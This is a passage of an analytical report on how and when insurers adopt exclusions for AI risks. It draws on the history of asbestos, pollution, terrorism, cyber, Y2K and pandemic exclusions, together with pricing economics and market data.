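Insurers were quicker to exclude pollution than asbestos. They began excluding gradual pollution in the early 1970s, but some courts weakened the "sudden and accidental" wording, and in 1986 ISO replaced it with what lawyers call the "absolute" pollution exclusion.

The new wording did not apply to the policies sold from 1973 to 1985. An insurer that had covered the same factory throughout could have thirteen annual policies with an exclusion that worked in some states but not in others. The "absolute" clause was also disputed, and almost four decades later Weinstein and Kyle (2023) reported in *Key Developments in Environmental Insurance Coverage* that courts were still refining the scope of such exclusions. AM Best expects environmental claims to cost insurers $46 billion in total.

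AI exclusions could fail in the same way, since courts have had little chance to interpret them. If a state's highest court reads ISO's generative AI wording narrowly in 2032, even insurers that adopted it early will have sold six years of policies in that state that may cover losses they meant to exclude. A better clause in 2033 will not change those policies.

### How mass torts changed insurance

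Asbestos and pollution also changed insurance law itself. In *What History Can Tell Us About the Future of Insurance and Litigation*, Abraham and Baker (2022) distinguish technologies that created new kinds of insurance, such as cars and computers, from developments that changed how courts interpret insurance. They place mass torts, in which large numbers of people sue over similar injuries, in the second group and say these suits helped create modern insurance law. AI could belong in either group, and people who expect it to follow asbestos rather than cyber insurance are in effect predicting that it will belong in the second.

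Insurers have since retreated from much of the risk of mass torts. In *Where's the Insurance in Mass Tort Litigation?* (2023), Tom Baker examined how much insurance still matters in these lawsuits, drawing on his long experience in the field and on 48 confidential interviews he conducted over six months from August 2022. His interviewees included 14 lawyers for claimants, seven for defendants, four mediators and two former general counsels of large insurers. He found them through his contacts and their referrals, so the sample isn't random. He had planned to interview equal numbers of lawyers on each side, but shifted toward claimants' lawyers when he learned how small a part liability insurance played.

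In ordinary injury cases, lawyers shape a claim to fit the defendant's insurance. Baker found that in mass torts they pay little attention to insurance unless the defendant is close to insolvency. Defendants run their own defence, settle with their own money and pursue their insurers later, which one mediator called "pay and chase". Lawyers told Baker that most drug companies and many medical device makers had not bought commercial product liability insurance for at least ten years.

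Some of his interviewees thought this picture was exaggerated. Two claimants' lawyers suspected their colleagues of bravado, and one said insurance matters "in the middle", between small cases with plenty of cover and big cases against rich companies. The two former general counsels said insurers still paid for a lot, but less visibly, through reinsurance, high layers of excess cover and old occurrence policies, under which they were still paying asbestos and sex abuse claims. In the Boy Scouts of America bankruptcy, the judge warned that without a settlement with the organisation's two main insurers, the cases would become a "morass of coverage litigation".

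If AI claims develop in the same way, a large developer might pay thousands of claimants from its own funds, regardless of what its insurers exclude. Late exclusions would then matter most to medium-sized businesses that use AI and could not survive a large judgment without insurance. The first rulings suggest that these businesses may often be liable. Insurance Insider found that when a business presents an AI system's output as its own, courts have tended to hold the business responsible, even though another company built the system.

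Baker also questions whether uncertainty alone explains why insurers withdrew. Investors who lend to claimants' law firms, and are repaid only if the cases succeed, have to price the same lawsuits. He thinks liability insurers should be able to do so too, and that their policies may not be what large companies want to buy.

### Which AI harms could build up unseen

A long delay before an injury does not trigger old policies. Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to design a pipe fitting in 2025, and the fitting bursts and floods a building in 2035. The damage occurs in 2035, so that year's occurrence policy applies, and an AI exclusion in it would work as the insurer intended. But if the fitting leaks inside a wall from 2026 until someone notices in 2035, policies from all ten years could apply. AI would therefore resemble asbestos only if it caused harm that started early and went unnoticed for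 years.

Some physical injuries could fit this pattern. A medical device that uses AI might give thousands of patients slightly the wrong dose, and nobody might connect their symptoms for years. A chatbot might gradually worsen a user's mental illness, though insurers could dispute whether purely mental harm is a "bodily injury". The evidence that either is happening on a large scale is far weaker than the evidence about asbestos in Selikoff's 1965 survey. But the 1945 shipyard survey shows why having few early claims is weak evidence that a slow harm is absent.

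The best-known AI losses so far, such as Arup's, have been quick and financial. Insurance Insider describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's terms did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. In another case, an American court penalised a lawyer for citing cases that an AI system had invented. None of these losses involved bodily injury or property damage, so the main part of a general liability policy would not have covered them. Each also became apparent soon after the mistake, which leaves insurers little time to issue more policies before they learn of the loss.

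Claims-made policies remove much of the remaining problem. Insurance Insider considers the most exposed lines to be general liability, E&O, D&O and professional indemnity (the British name for cover against professional mistakes), and insurers usually write all but general liability on a claims-made basis. An AI exclusion added to an E&O policy at the January 2027 renewal would bar a claim made that year over advice given in 2024. Berkley wrote its "absolute" exclusion for this kind of policy. However, customers can often report a problem before renewal and have the old policy cover any claim that follows, so news of a coming exclusion could bring a rush of reports.

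The asbestos forecast is strongest for general liability, where occurrence policies remain common. *The Tale of a Tail* (Hogg, 1998) describes the insurance industry's "decision to switch" to claims-made policies, but the switch was never complete. Even in general liability, courts might not treat AI like asbestos. Law Journal Newsletters (2015) reported that Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply the continuous trigger to environmental contamination because it found contamination too unlike asbestos, and allowed cover under only one of four policies. Some courts also apply a "known loss" rule, which Lathrop GPM describes as barring cover for a liability that was certain, or sometimes probable, when the policy began. A company that knew its AI was injuring people might get nothing from the policies it bought afterward.

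Insurers have also had more warning this time. Abraham's *The Insurance Effects of Regulation by Litigation* argues that lawsuits affect insurance most when the liability is "potentially sizable and unpredicted". AI liability may be sizable, but insurers have publicly predicted it since at least 2025, before any ruling with consequences like *Borel*'s.

Insurers also have fewer old policies exposed than they did with asbestos, at least for generative AI. A business that bought $10 million of occurrence cover every January had three full years of policies, or $30 million of cover, between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the arrival of ISO's exclusions in January 2026. But insurers were still using those exclusions sparingly in mid-2026, and each renewal without one adds another $10 million.

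## The view that AI exclusions will mostly go unused

Supporters of the fourth forecast expect insurers to file AI exclusions, as many already have, but leave them out of most of the policies they sell. This forecast doesn't rest on an earlier case. Businesses now use AI to advise clients, hire staff and write to customers, so an insurer that excludes AI losses also removes much of the ordinary cover its customers want. Insurers are also competing hard for business, so one that offers less cover than its rivals risks losing customers.

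In June 2026, Insurance Insider came closest to stating the whole forecast. Some of its sources thought insurers were reluctant to limit cover while the casualty market (mainly liability insurance) was softening, which would explain why the filed exclusions were seldom used. AIG's statement that it had no plans to use its own exclusions fits this view.

### Why AI is hard to cut out

An insurer can name and exclude a data breach or a ransomware attack because each is a distinct event. An AI system's output usually becomes something the business itself does, such as giving advice or rejecting a job applicant. Bill Pieroni of DXC told Insurance Insider that with silent cyber "you could wall that off", and he expects AI to be a much deeper problem.

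The early rulings against businesses that relied on AI support him. Rosehana Amin, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, said a business is responsible for what its AI agent tells people because the AI is "just a tool". The developer may not be liable at all. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation suit over ChatGPT output that said the claimant had embezzled money. Claims therefore fall under whichever policy covers that part of the business, which might be employment practices insurance for a biased hiring tool or E&O for bad advice. Insurance Insider concludes that it is nearly impossible to write a single endorsement covering all of these claims.

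John Doyle of Marsh also warned against broad exclusions in October. He said there had been very few claims so far and that Marsh wanted to understand how AI risks add up across customers. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, divided those risks into two groups, Saini reports. In the first, AI causes a familiar kind of loss in a new way, and Studer thinks it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways". An exclusion there would lead to disputes and gaps in cover. The second group reveals flaws in existing products, which insurers could fix. He said there might also be risks unique to AI, though Marsh wasn't certain. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in policies that its clients think are worth buying.

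Suppose a furniture shop uses a chatbot to write assembly instructions, an employee edits them, and a shelf falls on a customer. To rely on ISO's broadest exclusion, the insurer would have to show that the injury arose out of the chatbot's text. The shop would blame a short screw or the employee's edit.

But insurers can avoid some of these arguments by writing a wider clause, as Berkley did. One presenter told the Big "I" that the language insurers were developing could become "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". The difficulty of separating AI from everything else is therefore mostly a commercial obstacle, because a clause wide enough to reduce disputes over causes also removes so much cover that customers have reason to look elsewhere.

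A senior British underwriter had a different objection, telling Insurance Insider that the American forms address chatbots and generative AI but don't effectively reach AI agents. That gap may be closing, since the presenters who spoke to the Big "I" found that more filings now define generative AI to include autonomous agents.

### One insurer's choice

An example with invented figures shows when an exclusion is worth losing customers over. Let *M* be the insurer's yearly margin on an account before any AI losses, *L* the AI loss it expects on that account, and *C* the cost of holding capital in case many AI losses arrive at once. The insurer needs that capital for cases like Lyons's faulty vision system, which could produce thousands of identical claims. Let *r* be the share of customers who leave if the insurer excludes AI.

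If the insurer covers AI, it earns *M* − *L* − *C* on each customer. If it excludes AI, it earns the full *M*, but only on the customers who stay, which averages (1 − *r*) × *M* over the original group. Excluding therefore pays when

*r* < (*L* + *C*) / *M*

With *M* = $5,000, *L* = $500 and *C* = $250, the threshold is 15%. An insurer with 100 such customers earns $425,000 if it covers AI. If it excludes AI, it earns $450,000 after losing ten customers and $400,000 after losing twenty.

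In a soft market, customers can find another insurer more easily, which raises *r*, but price cuts also shrink *M*, which raises the threshold. If the margin falls to $3,000, insurers gain by excluding as long as fewer than 25% of customers leave. The forecast holds only if *r* rises more than the threshold does. It probably did in mid-2026, because insurers were still very profitable, according to *Q2 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Dropping, Except for US Casualty* (Howard, 2026).

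The illustration also assumes that customers notice the exclusion. Lucas wrote in November that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover, and customers won't leave over an exclusion they haven't read. Brokers do have a reason to read it, since a client with an unpaid claim may sue them for missing it. Customers who object also differ in bargaining power. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, explains in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) that the chance of changing the terms depends partly on how much the customer matters to the insurer and on the broker's relationship with the underwriter. A large manufacturer may get the clause deleted while a small supplier has to accept it.

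An insurer could also cover AI and charge extra for it. Alana McMullin, the insurance defence lawyer, told Jergler that some insurers may do this. In the illustration, an extra $750 a year would cover both *L* and *C*, but customers might also leave over the charge if a rival did not add one.

### When rivals exclude too

The share of customers who leave depends on whether rival insurers cover AI. Suppose 30% of customers care enough about AI cover to move, and each customer's broker gets quotes from three rival insurers. A customer who wants to move will stay only if all three rivals also exclude AI.

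| Rivals that exclude AI | Customers the insurer loses by excluding | Does excluding pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | No |
| Half | 26% | No |
| Three-quarters | 17% | No |
| Nine in ten | 8% | Yes |
| All | None | Yes |

An insurer does better by keeping AI cover until about 79% of its rivals exclude it, even if all insurers would prefer to exclude it together. This would explain why many insurers could file exclusions but few use them.

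A shared standard form makes it easier for a market to cross that level. Once regulators have approved ISO's forms, many insurers can start using them at the same renewals without agreeing to do so. But the form doesn't make any insurer go first. An insurer also has to believe that most of its rivals are about to act, and public filings are one of the few signs it has.

An exclusion in reinsurance treaties would have a stronger effect because it changes each insurer's own costs. If reinsurers stopped sharing AI losses and *C* rose from $250 to $2,000, the threshold would go from 15% to 50%. Only 30% of customers would ever leave over AI, so an insurer would gain by excluding it even if all its rivals kept the cover. If reinsurers made the change at the same January renewals, they could move the whole market to exclusions within a year.

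### The customers who come looking for cover

The table includes the customers an insurer would lose but not those it could win. If almost every rival excludes AI, an insurer that keeps the cover can take their dissatisfied customers. On the original figures, it earns $4,250 per customer, compared with $5,000 for an insurer that excludes AI, so it earns more in total once its customer base has grown by about 18%. Insurance Insider also warns that insurers relying on exclusions may lose business to those that offer cover.

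If an insurer keeps AI cover while its rivals drop it, the customers most eager to switch to it are likely to be those with the most AI risk, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose one customer in ten uses AI heavily and has an expected AI loss of $3,200 a year, while the other nine have expected losses of $200 each. The average is $500, but the insurer would attract mainly the heavy users.

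The insurer can still profit from heavy users, because each one brings in $5,000 before AI losses, which leaves $1,550 after *L* and *C*. The danger comes from accumulation. Heavy users may all depend on the same few AI models, so an insurer with many of them needs more capital for each one. If *C* reached $2,000, the insurer would lose $200 a year on every heavy user. Adverse selection and a treaty exclusion would therefore reinforce each other.

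Insurers could respond by screening customers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that they offer full cover only to customers who test and document their AI systems, as cyber insurers require security measures. But insurers don't yet know which precautions prevent AI losses, and competition discourages them from asking awkward questions. According to Howard, the broker Marsh found that underwriters tended to ease their scrutiny in the second quarter of 2026.

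Insurers could also exclude AI only for heavy users. The threshold for heavy users is 69%, against 9% for everyone else, so the same insurer could sensibly use the clause on one account in ten and leave it off the rest. The Big "I" describes underwriters applying filed forms case by case in a similar way. The forecast would then hold for most customers but not for the businesses with the most to lose.

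### How soft the liability market is

Marsh's global index of commercial insurance prices fell 5% in the third quarter of 2026, its ninth straight quarterly fall. Buyers also got broader terms, higher limits and lower deductibles, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026). Insurers that are widening cover to win business seem unlikely to add a broad new exclusion.

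Liability insurance is the exception to falling prices. Marsh's global casualty prices rose 3% in the first quarter, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Fall 5%* (2026), then 2% and 1% in the next two quarters, and American lawsuits drove the increases. In NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), state regulators also judged the casualty market to be firm because of large verdicts. Prices were still rising, so Insurance Insider's sources were right that the casualty market was softening only if they meant that the increases were getting smaller.

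Two American surveys show the differences between lines of insurance. The Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers (CIAB) asks its members about premiums each quarter. *Commercial Property Rate Cuts Deepen As Soft Market Spreads* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports the second-quarter results, and *Commercial Property Premium Decreases of 6.2% Drive Overall Soft Q3* (Hemenway, 2026) reports the third-quarter results. The Ivans index, described in *Ivans* (Insurance Journal, 2026), tracks what customers pay at renewal.

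| Line | CIAB, 2026 | Ivans, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | +5.3% (second quarter) | +6.08% |
| General liability | +1.8% (second quarter) | +3.10% |
| D&O | −4.1% (third quarter) | No figure |
| Commercial property | −6.2% (third quarter) | +5.37% |

The surveys disagree about property, so small differences between them mean little. Both show general liability and umbrella prices rising, not moving in opposite directions, with umbrella rising faster. The gap may be narrowing. In the third quarter, CIAB found increases of 3.1% or less in every major line except commercial auto, so umbrella had slowed from 5.3%.

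Large companies have faced a much harder umbrella market than the averages suggest. For the last quarter of 2025, CIAB put the average umbrella increase at 4.7%, while Marsh reported a 19% rise in American umbrella and excess prices, according to Carrier Management (2026). Marsh's index leans toward large accounts, which probably explains most of the difference. In CIAB's survey for the second quarter of 2026, 40% of brokers said umbrella insurers were offering less capacity.

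The large share of AI filings in umbrella and excess lines fits the competition model. Customers for this coverage have fewer alternatives, so an insurer loses less business by adding an exclusion. Under this model, insurers would use their exclusions first in the upper layers of large companies' coverage and last in the basic policies of small firms, although large companies are also in the best position to negotiate.

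D&O insurance will be a useful test of this view. Prices there are falling faster than in the other liability lines, so competition should discourage new exclusions. But McMullin told Jergler that she expected insurers to use AI exclusions most aggressively in D&O and E&O, because many AI lawsuits concern what companies told their shareholders. If she turns out to be right while D&O prices are still falling, it will mean that insurers worried more about claims than about losing customers.

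### What could bring the clauses into use

One large AI loss could lead every insurer to raise both *L* and *C*. If both rose to $1,000, the threshold would reach 40%, and each insurer would do better to exclude AI, whatever its rivals did. Smaller claims could have the same effect more slowly. The broker Gallagher counted 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Jergler, though many were copyright and patent disputes that a standard liability policy might not cover.

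The market could also harden for reasons unrelated to AI. Hemenway reports that Marsh partly credited a quiet American hurricane season for the plentiful capital that kept competition strong in autumn 2026. A bad season in 2027 could use up some of that capital, which would leave customers with fewer quotes and make it safer for insurers to exclude AI. Liability insurers also have their own reasons to tighten terms. Verisk's *U.S. PC Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* reports that losses in excess and umbrella insurance were still getting worse even though the industry as a whole made money.

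Insurers could then act quickly because the forms are already written and many states have approved them. Joe Lam of Verisk told Jergler that without exclusions an underwriter might "walk away from the risk". In a hard market, a customer who refused the AI clause might get no quote at all.

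## What sets the timing of exclusions

Insurers can draft an exclusion years before it appears in many customers' policies. An exclusion wave therefore has two start dates, one for drafting and one for use, and they can have different causes. Possible causes include a large loss, a court ruling, a withdrawal of reinsurance, a regulator's demand, and the schedule on which ISO and similar bodies revise their standard forms.

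The table gives four dates for each of five risks. A large insured loss here means one that hurt many insurers under policies whose premiums did not account for the risk.

| Risk | First large insured loss | First exclusion by an insurer | First standard-form exclusion | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | June 2017 | About 2003 | November 2003 (London marine), May 2014 (ISO) | 2020 to 2021, at Lloyd's |
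| Terrorism, United States | September 2001 | January 2002, by reinsurers | December 2001 | Early 2002 |
| Asbestos | 1970s | Uncertain | Mid-1980s | Mid-1980s |
| Pandemic | 2020 | Uncertain, probably after 2003 | July 2006 | By 2020, in American property policies |
| AI | None by early December 2026 | 2025 | July 2025 | Not yet |

Several of these dates are approximate. Policies are private contracts, so nobody outside the market can be sure which insurer first excluded a risk. Asbestos losses built up through the 1970s, after the *Borel* ruling of 1973, and no single claim marks their start. The pandemic row lists Covid-19 as the first large loss, although insurers paid some smaller claims over SARS, an earlier respiratory disease, in 2003.

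The insurance industry responded fastest to terrorism. The Alaska Division of Insurance's *Withdrawal of Approval of Terrorism Exclusion Filings* (2002) records that the state received ISO's revised wording on 31 December 2001, less than four months after the attacks. The standard asbestos exclusions came about twelve years after *Borel*. For the other three risks, the exclusions came first. London's marine cyber clause came thirteen and a half years before NotPetya, and ISO's virus exclusion came nearly fourteen years before Covid-19. Standard exclusions took about two months to come into wide use for terrorism and sixteen years for cyber.

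Large losses don't explain why anyone started drafting the cyber or AI exclusions, and they explain the pandemic exclusion only if SARS counts as a large loss. They better explain why exclusions came into wide use, since terrorism, asbestos and cyber exclusions became common only after insurers had paid heavily.

### Rulings, regulators and the drafting calendar

Exclusions have been slow to follow court rulings. In response to the 1995 *Montrose* ruling, ISO introduced mandatory wording that excluded injury or damage the customer already knew about when the policy began. In Alaska, this wording applied only to policies written from September 2000, according to Rough Notes' *PF&M Companion*. It reached the main occurrence form in an edition that took effect from December 2001, according to IRMI's *The 2001 ISO CGL Revision*.

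ISO's drafting calendar affects when an exclusion becomes part of the standard policy more than when it first appears. The Big "I" lists editions of the general liability form from 1986, 1990, 1993, 1996, 1998, 2001, 2004 and 2007, two to four years apart. But ISO can issue an endorsement without waiting for a new edition, as it did with the terrorism exclusions.

Regulators can speed up or slow the spread of exclusions. London insurers had already had a suitable cyber clause for almost sixteen years when Lloyd's issued its July 2019 bulletin, and Lloyd's set its first cyber deadline less than six months after that. With terrorism, the biggest states slowed insurers down. California's commissioner rejected ISO's wording and New York's superintendent refused to approve it automatically, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New York, California Balk At ISO Terrorism Exclusions* (2002).

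Reinsurers can bring an exclusion into use fastest, but that doesn't explain why they withdraw when they do. Economists have two main explanations, which also apply to primary insurers.

### When no price suits both sides

Suppose an underwriter thinks the chance that a customer will cause a $10 million loss this year is between 0.1% and 2%. The fair price, which is the average loss with nothing added for costs or profit, is then between $10,000 and $200,000. If the insurer charges $200,000 to be safe, a customer who puts the chance at 0.2% will think the price is ten times too high. If the insurer charges $30,000 and the true chance is 2%, it loses an average of $170,000 a year on each such customer. The insurer can avoid both problems by excluding the risk from the policy.

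The figures are invented, but economists have measured the effect, which they call ambiguity aversion. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, brought together surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. In one, actuaries priced a warranty on a computer component that would cost $100 to repair. They priced it for a known 1% chance of failure and for an uncertain chance with the same best estimate. The fair price was $1 in every case. Converted into dollars, their median answers for an insurer with 100,000 warranties were:

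| | Components fail independently | All components fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance known to be 1% | $1.05 | $1.22 |
| Chance uncertain, best estimate 1% | $2.00 | $11.11 |

Uncertainty about the odds roughly doubled the price actuaries set when failures were independent, and multiplied it by nine when one fault would hit every customer. The second case is closer to the failure of a widely used AI model. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each scenario, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but the gap is very large. Six other actuaries, all given the uncertain version, refused to insure the risk.

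The underwriters priced insurance against a leak from an underground storage tank, with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. They asked for $17,500 on average when both the chance and the size of the loss were known, and $32,300 when both were uncertain. The reinsurers doubled their price for covering a batch of defective products when both went from known to uncertain.

Underwriters at only 43 of 190 companies answered these questionnaires, as did only 9% of the reinsurers. The questionnaires also measured prices rather than exclusions, so Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed reinsurers about when they would refuse a risk altogether. Reinsurers said they would probably cover a risk that was unfamiliar, or that experts disagreed about, though they might charge more. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected "there is something you don't know that could make a difference".

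That distinction is useful for AI. An underwriter who knows which AI tools a customer uses but has no claims history for them is in the first position and could charge extra. An underwriter who can't find out which tools the customer's staff use is in the second.

Insurers and customers could still agree on a price if customers disliked the uncertainty as much as insurers do, because customers would then pay more to avoid it. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, ambiguity, and insurance*, tested this by asking people, including professional actuaries, to set prices both as buyers and as insurers. They found that people in both roles were averse to ambiguity when losses were unlikely, but those acting as insurers were more averse. A later paper, *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, attributes the collapse of private pollution cover and the government's role in flood and nuclear insurance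 partly to ambiguity.

If ambiguity drives exclusions, insurers should write them when a risk is new, possibly before it has cost them anything.

### When losses use up capital

The other explanation is that insurers add exclusions after a large loss. In the standard model of insurance pricing, which *Price, Financial Quality and Capital Flows* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) calls the arbitrage model, an insurer can always raise capital at the market rate. Its price reflects expected losses and expenses, adjusted for tax, market risk and the time before it has to pay claims. A year of heavy losses would not make insurers withdraw, because investors would replace the lost money.

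The capacity-constraint theory drops that assumption. Managers know more about an insurer's condition than outside investors do, so investors are wary of buying its new shares. Issuing shares also costs money. According to Harrington, Niehaus and Yu's review, *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* (2013), all models of this kind assume that outside capital costs more than the insurer's retained funds.

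In another invented example, an insurer has $100 million of capital and $250 million of annual premium income, a ratio of 2.5. Kunreuther and colleagues report that American regulators might look more closely at an insurer whose premiums exceeded three times its capital. A $30 million loss cuts this insurer's capital to $70 million and raises the ratio to about 3.6. To get back to 3, it must raise about $13 million of new capital or cut its premium income to $210 million. Customers can go elsewhere if only one insurer has this problem, but if a disaster hits most insurers at once, cover shrinks and prices rise across the market until profits have rebuilt the capital.

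Higher prices can at first worsen an insurer's ratio of premiums to capital. If customers buy almost as much cover as before, premiums go up while capital stays low. According to Harrington and colleagues, the economist Ralph Winter worked out this effect in an extension of his model. An exclusion lets the insurer take less risk without collecting more premium, which may be why insurers both withdrew cover and raised prices in early 2002.

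Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, tested the theory on four lines of insurance and found that unexpected falls in capacity raised prices and profits. *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* also found support for it in industry figures from 1949 to 1990. Winter (1994) presented another version in *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, but in the 1980s insurers' capital and loss ratios moved in the opposite way to what his model implied. He suggested that this was partly because his figures left out reinsurers' capital, but Harrington and colleagues treat the question as open.

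That exception matters because asbestos and "absolute" pollution exclusions became standard in the 1980s. Harrington and colleagues cite evidence that much of the decade's shortage of cover came from higher claims forecasts and greater uncertainty about claims. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, likewise inferred that a shift in losses had caused large forecasting errors across the industry. Ambiguity therefore seems to fit the asbestos exclusions better than a capital shock does, while both fit the terrorism exclusions. But nearly all this research measures prices and profits, so it's only indirect evidence about policy wording.

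The two mechanisms can also work together. Kunreuther and colleagues argue that a shortage of capital has the greatest effect on the most uncertain risks. A shock could then determine when insurers cut back, and ambiguity which risks they cut. The shock could come from a different line of insurance, since one model in Harrington and colleagues' review implies that a loss in any line affects prices in the others. Nobody can predict when such a shock will come. *Loss Ratio Dynamics* (2022) tested for predictable insurance cycles and found none.

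### Exclusions for a loss that had a date

The Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem is a clear case of insurers writing exclusions before any loss. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Underwriters feared that sprinklers and alarms would fail and that shareholders would sue directors who hadn't prepared.

Insurers had no past Y2K claims to work from. James (2025), who ran an insurance agency for technology companies at the time, recalls in *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance* estimates of $600 billion to fix the software and $1 trillion in total claims, lawsuits and expenses. She says many in the industry dismissed such figures as speculation by mid-1999. She gives the $600 billion as an American cost, but it was probably a worldwide one. Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (February 2000) put the worldwide cost of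 repairs at about $200 billion.

Some insurers sold cover first. AIG began in early 1997, charging premiums as high as 80% of the cover and offering rebates if losses were low. James says the investment firm Fidelity paid $75 million for a $100 million policy. At that price the customer was mostly insuring itself. AIG had withdrawn the product by August 1998 because the customers still coming forward, whom one of its executives called "desperate people," were the ones most likely to claim.

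ISO had filed its year 2000 exclusions by December 1997 and planned to introduce them by 1 April 1998. Eighteen states had already approved them or responded under their own rules, according to Business Insurance's *ISO Giving Insurers Options for Covering Year 2000 Risks* (1997). The Association of British Insurers had issued its own drafts a month earlier. General liability insurers could exclude the risk completely, only for products and finished work, or everywhere except at named sites, or they could leave the policy unchanged.

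ISO also offered a buy-back but left the premium blank. Kowatch (1998) explained in *ISO Form & Endorsement Changes* that ISO had developed no rates because "no credible statistics are available". The risk was too ambiguous for ISO to suggest any price.

None of the pressures behind the terrorism exclusions was present with Y2K. No loss had drained insurers' capital, and reinsurers were not forcing insurers to exclude the risk. Tom Greene, an executive at Chartwell Re, told Business Insurance that reinsurers probably wouldn't risk losing a client by excluding Y2K if the client's own policies covered it.

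Of the risks in the table, only the year 2000 problem came with a date, which gave insurers a deadline. Eugene Anderson, a lawyer for policyholders, pointed out that the standard liability policies that mattered were those in force in December 1999 and January 2000. Almost every annual policy in force at midnight on 31 December 1999 had begun during 1999, so an insurer needed its exclusion approved by about the start of that year. ISO's target left nine months to spare.

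### How the states responded

Property exclusions spread differently from liability exclusions. ISO made its Year 2000 property exclusion mandatory, arguing that it only restated what the policy already left out. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin* reported that most states had approved the exclusion and expected it to become nearly universal within a year. In many states, insurers had to attach it to standard business property policies as a condition of approval. Multi-year policies that would not renew until after 1999 could remain without it.

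The liability exclusions were optional, and several states tried to stop insurers from adding them to every policy:

- In August 1998 Texas refused to approve liability exclusions for blanket use. Insurers wanting to exclude shops, hotels, churches or schools had to justify it by class or customer, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Year 2000 Coverage and Endorsements* (1998). Texas hadn't accepted ISO's property forms either.
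- In September Kansas required insurers to assess each customer separately and told them not to use the exclusion on customers who had fixed their computers. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) also urged insurers to sell a buy-back, and warned that the commissioner might seek legislation if many people couldn't get cover.
- In January 1999 Missouri told insurers not to add exclusions in the middle of a policy and asked them to report twice a year on how much Y2K cover they were providing. Schulte (1999), who ran the state's property and casualty section, set out the terms in *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements*.
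- The Indiana Department of Insurance (1999) was still clarifying its rules on 12 August 1999, less than five months before the date.

Texas exempted large commercial customers, because its form filing rules didn't apply to them. The protections therefore went mainly to smaller businesses.

### What became of the clauses

Very little went wrong. In February 2000 the rating agency Standard & Poor's said insurers had received only a nominal number of claims. Its one real worry was that companies would try to recover their repair costs, and some did, under clauses that cover the cost of preventing an insured loss. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that about 18 businesses were pursuing such claims in December 2000, when a court decided the first, brought by Xerox.

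Y2K exclusions persisted after 2000. PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial General Liability Endorsements* (2003) still lists ISO's Y2K forms, though the list shows which forms insurers could use, not how many did. PropertyCasualty360's *Date Recognition* (2004) advised that some D&O insurers might still be adding the exclusion to new policies. They had reason to, because a hidden fault could surface late and D&O policies can cover claims over earlier conduct.

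The reason is much weaker for aircraft. London's aviation insurers attached their "date recognition" exclusion to a new standard policy they published in August 2014 (HFW, *General Aviation insurance*, 2015). A Czech airport's insurance documents from 2020 contain the same type of clause (Czech Register of Contracts, 2020). Missouri's bulletin restricting the exclusions had lapsed in October 2000.

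An insurer gains almost nothing by deleting an old exclusion. It might have to file the policy again, and a court could read the deletion as a sign that the risk is now covered. Customers have no reason to bargain over a clause that will never affect them. By contrast, government action ended the terrorism exclusions. Alaska withdrew its approval of them on 10 December 2002, two weeks after President Bush signed the law that overrode them.

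### AI without a deadline

With AI, as with Y2K, ISO wrote the standard form before any market-wide loss, and insurers had filed exclusions in nearly every state within about a year. Only the filing was fast for AI, though, because insurers have no deadline for using an AI exclusion. A Y2K exclusion had to be in the policy by the 1999 renewal to be of any use, but an insurer can leave out an AI exclusion for another year if it accepts one more year's exposure. Insurers also had plenty of capital in 2026, so the capital-shock mechanism did not apply either. The remaining mechanism is ambiguity, which gives insurers a reason to have the wording ready but, according to the reinsurers' interviews, often leads them to raise the price instead of refusing cover. This combination would explain why insurers had filed many forms by mid-2026 but were using few of them.

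If insurers begin using the exclusions widely, they probably won't drop them after a few years without losses. Y2K clauses lasted through two decades without losses. An optional endorsement is still easier to drop than a clause in the main form, since a broker can ask for a policy without it. The exclusions would be harder to remove if ISO moved its AI wording into the general liability policy itself, as it did with the known-injury wording in 2001, because customers would then need a separate endorsement to get the cover back.

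### The risks missing from the table

The table includes only risks that insurers excluded, five in all. Risks that insurers chose to price or kept covering have no exclusion date, so there is no interval to measure. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, is missing because no wave of exclusions followed it. The intervals show how long exclusions took when they came, but not how often a new risk leads to exclusions or how often insurers file a clause and then leave it unused.

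The cases also aren't independent. ISO drafted standard exclusions for cyber, terrorism, pandemics and AI, so its working habits affect four of the five cases. Many of the insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2025 had dealt with silent cyber, and may have acted sooner because of it. Even if the cases were independent, five would be too few to estimate a typical interval, especially since the known intervals range from under four months to nearly fourteen years and whether the loss or the form came first varies.

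The last date for AI in the table is still blank because AI exclusions are not yet widely used. Most histories leave out risks whose exclusions never became widely used, and a table that did the same would not yet include AI.

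## Pandemic business interruption in the United States and Britain

When Covid-19 closed businesses in March 2020, American insurers had been able to use a standard virus exclusion for about thirteen years, while British insurers had no equivalent in common use. Comparing the two countries is therefore a good test of whether an exclusion written well before a loss keeps insurers and their customers out of court.

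### Cover for lost income

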